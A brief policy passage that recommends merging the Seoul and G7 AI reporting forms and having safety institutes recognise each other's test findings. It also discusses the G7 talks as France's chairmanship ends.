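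Governments would probably do best to combine the Seoul and G7 reports in one form and have willing institutes try recognizing a few of each other's test findings. Both steps use existing bodies, and governments could reverse either one if it failed. Neither would give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release, which would require legislation or a binding international agreement. The G7 talks that ministers promised in May would be a natural place to begin, but France has less than a month left as G7 chair. For the talks to continue, the United States would have to take them over in January, or the OECD and the institutes would have to continue without the G7.
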